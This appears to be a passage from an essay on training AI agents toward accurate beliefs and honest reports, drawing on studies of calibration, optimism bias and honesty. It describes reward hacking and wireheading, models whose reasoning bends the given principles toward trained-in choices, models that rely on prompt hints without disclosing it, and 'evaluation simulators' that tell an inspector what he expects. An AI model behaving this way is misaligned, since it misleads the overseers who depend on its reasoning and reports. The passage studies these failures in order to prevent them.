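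### Decisions under nine cost ratios

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very close to the nine-contract one. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no decisions with the same nine thresholds. In one task, the model read a weather description and decided whether to issue a hail warning. In another, it read a patient's notes and decided whether to investigate an infection. The researchers knew the correct probabilities because the cases came from explicit probability models.

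They rewarded some copies of the model only for good decisions and others only for accurate forecasts. A third group got an equal mix of both kinds of example. After training, they asked the copies for forecasts and decisions in separate conversations. The table shows how much each kind of training reduced regret, as a fraction of the largest possible regret. It also shows the reduction in *belief loss*, which is the regret that would result from acting on the model's stated probability.

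| Reward for | Hail: regret | Hail: belief loss | Patients: regret | Patients: belief loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 0.184 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.035 |
| Forecasts | 0.024 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.079 |
| Half of each | 0.159 | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.069 |

Practice with nine cost ratios therefore improved the model's decisions much more than its stated beliefs. This is surprising because the two rewards are nearly equivalent in theory. If the two costs add up to 1, the squared penalty for a forecast equals twice the loss from decisions based on it, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. But an agent can make good decisions without ever stating the single number that a forecast requires.

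Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from evidence to action that bypasses explicit beliefs. The shortcut was more than a list of nine habits, since the improvement on the patient task carried over to decisions with a third option, to defer. When the model had to state a probability before deciding about hail, decision training reduced its regret by only 0.032. Forecast training reduced it by 0.111 under the same conditions, so a larger gain was possible. The small gain from decision training is some evidence against the idea that the model had a better estimate that it used for decisions but didn't report.

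The same team also had existing models make all nine decisions about the same evidence. One belief can explain a model's choices only if the model switches at most once as the threshold rises. On the hardest version of a task with tables of data, GPT-5.5 met this standard every time with medium reasoning and 84% of the time without reasoning. A version of Qwen 3.6 without reasoning met it 45% of the time. A model's choices can therefore imply different beliefs about the same facts when only the costs change, although reasoning seems to help.

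### How choosing makes an agent optimistic

An agent's beliefs about its own success have a different problem. Even if its estimate of each action's value is correct on average, the agent tends to overestimate the action it chooses, because it chooses the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the agent expects to get 0.5 on average but gets 0. With ten such actions, it expects to get 0.998 on average.

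The error can build up in agents that learn values by Bellman updates, because many of them use the estimated value of the best next action. If every state offers two equally good actions with errors like these, and γ is 0.9, the estimates settle about 4.5 too high. A standard remedy is to use one set of estimates to choose the action and another, independent set to value it. The second set's errors did not influence the choice, so they still average zero.

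Planning with a world model can make the problem worse. Suppose the delivery robot compares 1,000 routes, each worth 5. Its model values 999 of them correctly but values the last one at 9, because its map shows a road through a building. The robot will always choose that route, even though the model is right about all the others. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The optimistic model that Eysenbach and colleagues describe is biased because its training objective favours high returns, but a planner can exploit errors even in a model trained only for accuracy.

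Which errors make a plan look attractive depends on the client. The robot might use the same model for two clients but overestimate its chances in the north for one and in the south for the other. So even a model that is independent of goals can lead to beliefs about success that depend on the goal.

Varied training helps somewhat. A robot that drives into a building where it expected a road can learn that the road doesn't exist, and different clients lead it to different errors. But a planner with enough options will often find an error that hasn't been corrected yet.

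Optimism is also harmless if an agent overestimates all its options equally and only compares them with one another, but it leads to worse choices when one option has a known value. If the agent with two worthless actions could have a sure 0.3 instead, it would still choose a worthless action three times in four. Varied goals therefore correct this kind of optimism only if some of them include an option of known value.

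Language models are often trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this reward, guessing never does worse than admitting ignorance. This is true whatever the subject of the question, so the model has no reason to learn whether its chance of being right is 30% or 90%.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several paragraphs, then tested it on six other sets of questions. On those six sets, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.40 before training and 0.46 after ordinary training. When the reward also included a penalty for the squared error in stated confidence, the gap fell to 0.21, and accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary training. On questions like those used in training, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary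 training and 0.03 with the penalty.

We might worry that a model would choose answers it knows are wrong, since it can be certain about those. But if an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability, its expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²,

so the most probable answer is still the best one. The form of the penalty matters, however. With a logarithmic penalty, a wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31.

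*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends this approach to agents that use tools. It reports that stated confidence can become uninformative if the rewards for right and wrong answers overlap, so it keeps the two reward ranges separate.

### A separate signal for prediction

Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough* argues that different parts of a system often need different training signals. His example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that decides how the bird spends its time should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because the bird needs more practice then. No single signal can do both jobs, and Byrnes says that birds' brains use separate ones. By the same reasoning, the part of a system that interprets the world needs a signal that measures how well it predicts,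 as low-level sensory processing in the brain seems to have.

A reader commenting on *Reward Is Not Enough* objected that reward should eventually teach an agent that meets a threat to change its behaviour rather than its interpretation of the world. Byrnes replied that in his example the interpretation itself affects the reward, which makes it a version of *wireheading*, where an agent obtains reward by tampering with the signal. Reward can't teach an agent that wireheading is bad, because wireheading earns a high reward, so the solution has to involve the system's design. The reader later withdrew most of the objection because it had assumed a perfect reward signal from outside the agent.

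As with Ned and the spider, it matters where the reward comes from. If the repair agent's own perception determines whether a repair counts as successful, the agent is rewarded under every contract for seeing success everywhere. Its perception is then a shared factor, like the multiplier of 4, and training on more contracts won't correct it.

In both the hail and the stated-confidence experiments, scoring the model's forecasts improved its stated beliefs much more than rewarding its decisions or answers did. This supports training beliefs with a separate signal, even when reward comes from outside the agent.

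A separate training signal for predictions isn't enough either, because the agent may not use its predictions when it acts. In the hail task, training on forecasts greatly improved the model's stated beliefs but barely improved its decisions. Copies trained on both forecasts and decisions did well at both, but these experiments sent both signals to the same network, so they don't test Byrnes's suggestion of shielding the predictive part from reward altogether.

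Another reader returned to the essay more than five years later and thought that current AI systems had confirmed it, since most of their training is prediction and comparatively little is reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning usually adjusts the same network that learned to predict, so it could still distort what that network learned.

### Reasoning that bends toward the reward

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to look for such distortion. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studies *motivated reasoning*, which works toward a conclusion chosen in advance. Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B to prefer one kind of option, such as a small immediate payoff over a larger one later. The reward depended on the option the model recommended and the format of its response, but not on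 the quality of its reasoning. The researchers then gave the models a list of principles that called for the opposite choice.

As training went on, the models followed the principles less often, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to fit the choices they were trained to make. One model, instructed to seek the greatest long-term benefit, chose the immediate payoff and played down the larger one by suggesting "I may not even need it in a year". Models trained to prefer safe options found reasons for safety when the principles called for risk, and models trained to prefer risk did the reverse. The pattern also appeared in a fifth setting, where training rewarded compliance with harmful requests.

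Another language model rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One author rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's.

The evidence is limited. Howe and Carroll used one small model, fewer than 240 training examples per setting, and one run of each experiment. For the choices between options, their main prompt asked the model what it thought was right before it considered the principles, which may encourage it to justify a decision already made. The effect usually remained with a stricter prompt, but was less regular. Each model learned only one preference, so the experiments don't show whether varied goals would have prevented the problem.

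If training varied the goals, so that a model was sometimes rewarded for choosing the immediate payoff and sometimes for waiting, the model couldn't succeed by always arguing for one of them. But it could still learn to decide first and then claim whatever supports the decision. It might claim that it won't need the money in a year when told to favour the immediate payoff, and that it will need the money when told to favour waiting. If training scores only the final choice, this contradiction doesn't reduce the model's reward. To correct it, training would have to compare the model's claims across goals or check them against what happens.

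Rewarding reasoning that looks good is unlikely to work as well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewards based on the text may make reasoning look better without improving the process behind it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in their prompts without disclosing this proportionally more often.

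### Accurate beliefs and inaccurate reports

Biased reasoning is different from inaccurate reporting because, as Howe and Carroll note, a model could faithfully report biased reasoning. A model could also have accurate beliefs and not express them. In one set of tasks in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), an agent failed to answer in 63 of 300 attempts, although it had gathered enough evidence every time. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a model's stated reasons with the reasons that probes detect inside it, and finds that the two match best after the model has written out its reasoning. This suggests that the model constructs its reasons as it writes instead of reading them from an earlier internal state.

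Even an agent with accurate beliefs might not report them when asked. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *truthful* answers, which are true, from *honest* answers, which give what the agent considers most probable. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken call and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

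The difficulty is that someone has to judge which answers are true. Suppose an inspector opens every machine during training and rewards the agent for correctly saying whether each one is faulty. Later, the agent reports on sealed machines, which the inspector can judge only by ear. One is faulty but muffled, so it sounds fine to the inspector, but the agent can detect the fault from the machine's temperature. An honest agent reports the fault, but an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would judge correct, reports that the machine is sound. Both agents gave the same answers during training and earned the same reward.

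Friedl and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every *robustly capable* agent, meaning one that acts optimally under every change in conditions, is an evaluation simulator.

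Richens and Everitt used the same demanding standard to show that robust agents learn causal models. The impossibility result therefore assumes that the agent has an accurate model of whatever bears on its goal, and even this does not guarantee honest answers. The evaluation simulator also needs accurate beliefs, including beliefs about what the inspector can hear. More varied training might improve those beliefs and so help it tell the inspector what he expects.

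The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator when the evaluator makes no mistakes. It doesn't rule out methods that inspect the agent's internals instead of relying only on its behaviour. It assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and it covers questions that call for a single answer rather than a probability.

Scoring forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to find out what happened to score them. That is possible for hail and for machines that the inspector can open. Friedl and colleagues add that a scoring rule encourages honesty when it determines the agent's reward, but developers want an agent that stays honest when no reward depends on its answer.

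We could also infer the agent's beliefs from its choices instead of its reports, but this requires rewards that depend on the true state of the machines. If the inspector rewards repairs to sealed machines according to what he hears, the agent gets the most reward by repairing the machines that sound faulty to him. Its choices then reveal what it expects him to think, even if it knows he is wrong.
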